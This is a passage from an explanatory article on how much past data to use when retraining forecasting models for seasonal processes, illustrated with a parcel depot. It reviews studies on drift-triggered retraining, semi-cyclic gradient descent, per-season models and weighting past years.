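The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect. The autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a series and flags the points it reconstructs badly, did best with a sliding window. The spectral-residual method, which first converts the series into frequencies, did worse with one. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that discarding old data removed frequency information the method needed. The better choice of training history therefore depended on the detector as well as the data.

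They also retrained the autoencoder only when a drift detector raised an alarm. With a sliding window, it scored 0.41 on Yahoo, compared with 0.37 without retraining and 0.46 with weekly retraining. On the Amazon data, alarm-driven and daily retraining scored almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.37.

The Yahoo series last 31 to 61 days and the Amazon series 5 to 17 days. A sliding window half as long as a Yahoo series still contains at least two whole weeks, so it covers the full weekly cycle. These results support short windows for processes with short cycles, but they don't show whether short windows work for a yearly cycle.

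A second study, *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), used a longer record from the Dutch bank ING. It forecast processor and memory use two weeks ahead on eight machines, with one model for each of the 16 series. The bank retrained monthly because weekly retraining would have taken too much computing time, and because staff have to check each new model before it goes into use. The alternative was to check for drift at the end of each week and, if there was any, retrain on all the data so far. The detector compared eight features of the last two weeks of data, such as variance and autocorrelation, with the same features of an eight-week reference period.

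Alarm-driven retraining reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecast errors fell for seven series, stayed the same for one and rose for eight. On average, errors rose by 0.8%, mostly because of one machine, on which they rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. Without that machine, errors fell by an average of 0.9%.

The exception had short, sudden changes. After an alarm, the detector stays inactive until it has collected a new reference, and it seems to have missed changes that occurred in the meantime. The processor series on this machine also returned to its earlier state. The error of a model that was never retrained rose sharply in the first weeks and then fell again. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend monthly retraining for such series and alarm-driven retraining for the rest.

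The data ran from February to November 2023, so no month appeared more than once. The models took month and quarter as inputs, but no amount of retraining could add data from the same month of an earlier year.

In the third study, *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by retraining. They trained random forests to predict failures of disks and computing jobs, using a year of disk records from the storage company Backblaze, two months of job records from Alibaba and 29 days from Google. Retraining on recent data used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. Retraining when a drift detector raised an alarm used up to 40% less than retraining on a schedule, provided that the detector was reliable. That condition is hard to meet in a seasonal process, because a detector with the wrong reference data raises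 an alarm and triggers retraining every season. Even the Backblaze test could not show whether last year's data is useful, because the models were first trained on January to June and then tested on July to December.

### Training on data that arrive in a cycle

Some systems update one model continuously as data arrive, rather than retraining from scratch on stored data, so the model sees each season in turn. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Eichner, Koren and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes a model slightly after each record or small batch. It works best when the records come in random order.

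The paper's main example is federated learning on phones, which take part only when they are idle, charging and on a free wireless connection. Phones mostly meet these conditions at night, so English speakers in India and America contribute at different hours. The paper divides each cycle into m blocks of n records each and repeats the cycle K times, giving T = Kmn records. Each block has its own distribution, which stays the same across cycles.

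The theory covers convex problems, in which any local minimum of the loss is also the global one. Let B be a limit on the size of the model's parameters. Excess error is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the best single model within this limit. If the records come in random order, the excess error is at most of the order of

B ÷ √T

If they come in blocks, then for any method that processes them in that order and returns a single model, there is a problem on which the excess error is at least of the order of

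B ÷ K

The second expression does not contain n, so more records per block do not help. The proof uses a problem whose solution is a chain of steps, visible alternately in the first and second halves of the cycle. Each cycle reveals at most two new steps, however many records it contains. By this measure, two years of parcel data count as two cycles, regardless of the number of parcels.

For a Google keyboard model trained with 1.2 million updates over about four days, B/K is about 270 times B/√T. Those expressions omit constants, and with the constants in Eichner and colleagues' proofs, the guaranteed gap is only about twofold. That gap is also a worst case, and there would be no slowdown if all the blocks were alike.

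A depot that keeps its records can avoid the problem by shuffling them and using all of them in each retraining. The result matters for systems that cannot store data or that only update an existing model with the newest batch.

One remedy is to train a separate model for each block, using only that block's records. This removes the conflict, but with m blocks each model gets only 1/m of the data, so reaching the same guaranteed error takes m times as many records. Twelve monthly models would need twelve times as many records as one model trained in random order.

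Eichner and colleagues found a more efficient way to produce a model for each block. They train one model continuously through all the blocks and, for each block, average only the versions produced during that block. The December model is the average of all versions from past Decembers, which were also trained on data from the other months. The average error over all blocks has the same guarantee as training on data in random order, regardless of the number of blocks. An extended method also trains a separate model for each block and learns which of the two models suits that block better, in case one season is very different from the rest.

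The researchers tested the idea on 1.6 million Twitter posts, divided into six four-hour blocks over ten artificial days. They trained a simple classifier to identify positive posts, and discarded some posts so that two thirds were positive around midnight and one third around noon. The block-specific models consistently beat the single model from the same training process and did at least as well as one trained on posts in random order. The advantage over random order comes from an artificial difference in the share of positive posts that was identical every day, whereas a real December differs from the previous one.

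### Storing a model until its season returns

Ding and colleagues extend the method to many phones or companies training together. In their second algorithm, the server keeps a separate model for each block. When a block returns, the server reloads that block's model and continues training it, alongside a shared model that learns from every block. In each round, the participants measure both models' loss on their own data, and the model with the lower loss goes into the block's running average. In the image tests with artificial blocks, the two algorithms reached about 6% higher accuracy than ordinary federated averaging.

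A depot could do the same by saving its December model and reloading it the following December. For conditions without a fixed date, such as a heatwave, the analysts would have to compare new records with those from each stored model's training period to decide which one to load.

The stored model may be out of date. Suppose a new sorting line, installed in July, raises the depot's capacity from 12,000 to 14,000 parcels a day. On a day with 15,000 parcels, the stored model from last December predicts that 8% will be late, and a model trained on September to November predicts 2%. The true share is 4%. Comparing the two models' errors in the first days of December, as in Ding and colleagues' algorithm, would favour the recent model, although both are wrong. But the engineers know how much capacity the new line added. If the analysts shift the stored model's curve by those 2,000 parcels, it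 predicts 4%.

### Weighting past years

Full history and a sliding window are both ways of weighting past periods. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive the weights from the data instead, with a method called RIDER. It gives the period k steps back a weight βₖ, with all weights at least zero and adding up to 1, and trains the model on the weighted loss. The best weights minimise

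V(β) + β₁²r₁ + β₂²r₂ + … + β_K²r_K

V(β) measures how badly the weighted mixture of past periods represents the next one. The other terms penalise reliance on periods with few records, for which r is large. If small samples are the main problem, all records get equal weight. If change between periods is the main problem, the weights shift towards the newest period or fade exponentially with age, depending on how the changes are related over time.

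To estimate the weights, analysts choose summary measures, such as average speed at each location. They then find the mixture of earlier periods whose averages best match those of a later period.

RIDER treats changes between periods as random once analysts have accounted for trends and seasons. In a test on New York taxi trips, Jeong and colleagues accounted for the season by using only the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021 to predict how long rides would take from 15 to 31 December 2022. To account for differences between years, they weighted the training years by comparing travel speeds in each year's November with those in November 2022.

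Jeong and colleagues' method usually gave December 2020 a weight of zero, and it gave December 2019 slightly more weight than December 2021. They attribute this to the pandemic, whose effects were strongest in 2020 and still present in 2021. After a disruption like this, the newest season may be less useful for prediction than an older one. Their weights gave lower errors than pooling the three years or using 2021 alone. The differences were statistically significant over 100 random samples of trips, but all the samples came from the same four years, so the result is evidence about only one December.

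The other tests contain no such season. On the yearbook photographs, retraining the last layers of existing networks with RIDER raised accuracy for ten of eleven training methods, for example from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training. In forecasts of how much 15 stock indices would fluctuate, RIDER beat equal weights and a ten-week window but only matched exponential weights. For these forecasts, the researchers required that weights never rise with age. This version of RIDER would not suit the depot, because it could never give last December more weight than last month.

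Weights based on November could also mislead the depot. Its late share in November is 2% every year, regardless of how well it handles the peak of 15,000 parcels a day, so the comparison would not reveal a change in peak performance.

### Choosing the training history

A reasonable default is to keep every complete cycle to learn the seasonal pattern and the effect of the inputs, and to correct the level using the last few weeks of data. The analysts should drop or down-weight older records only if they know of a break, such as a new sorting line, or if a test shows that those records make predictions worse. If a break has made the old relation useless and no full cycle has passed since, a short window may be the best choice for months similar to those it covers. Predicting the coming peak then requires one of the other remedies, such as engineering knowledge or a human planner.

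To justify using a shorter history, the depot would need a rolling-origin evaluation in which only the training history differs. It could compare the last three months, the last twelve months, the full history, and the full history with a correction for the recent level. Each version should be retrained on the schedule the depot intends to use and should predict as far ahead as its managers plan.

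The test months must cover a full cycle, with at least one full year of records before the first of them. Without that year, the full history contains no earlier example of the season being tested, as in the IT studies, and training on it is unlikely to show much benefit. Analysts should compare the errors month by month, because a yearly average would hide most of the difference in December.

A two-year record provides only one December for this comparison. If the short window performs better in that month, the analysts should look for a reason, such as a strike the year before or a change in equipment, before discarding the only other December in the record.
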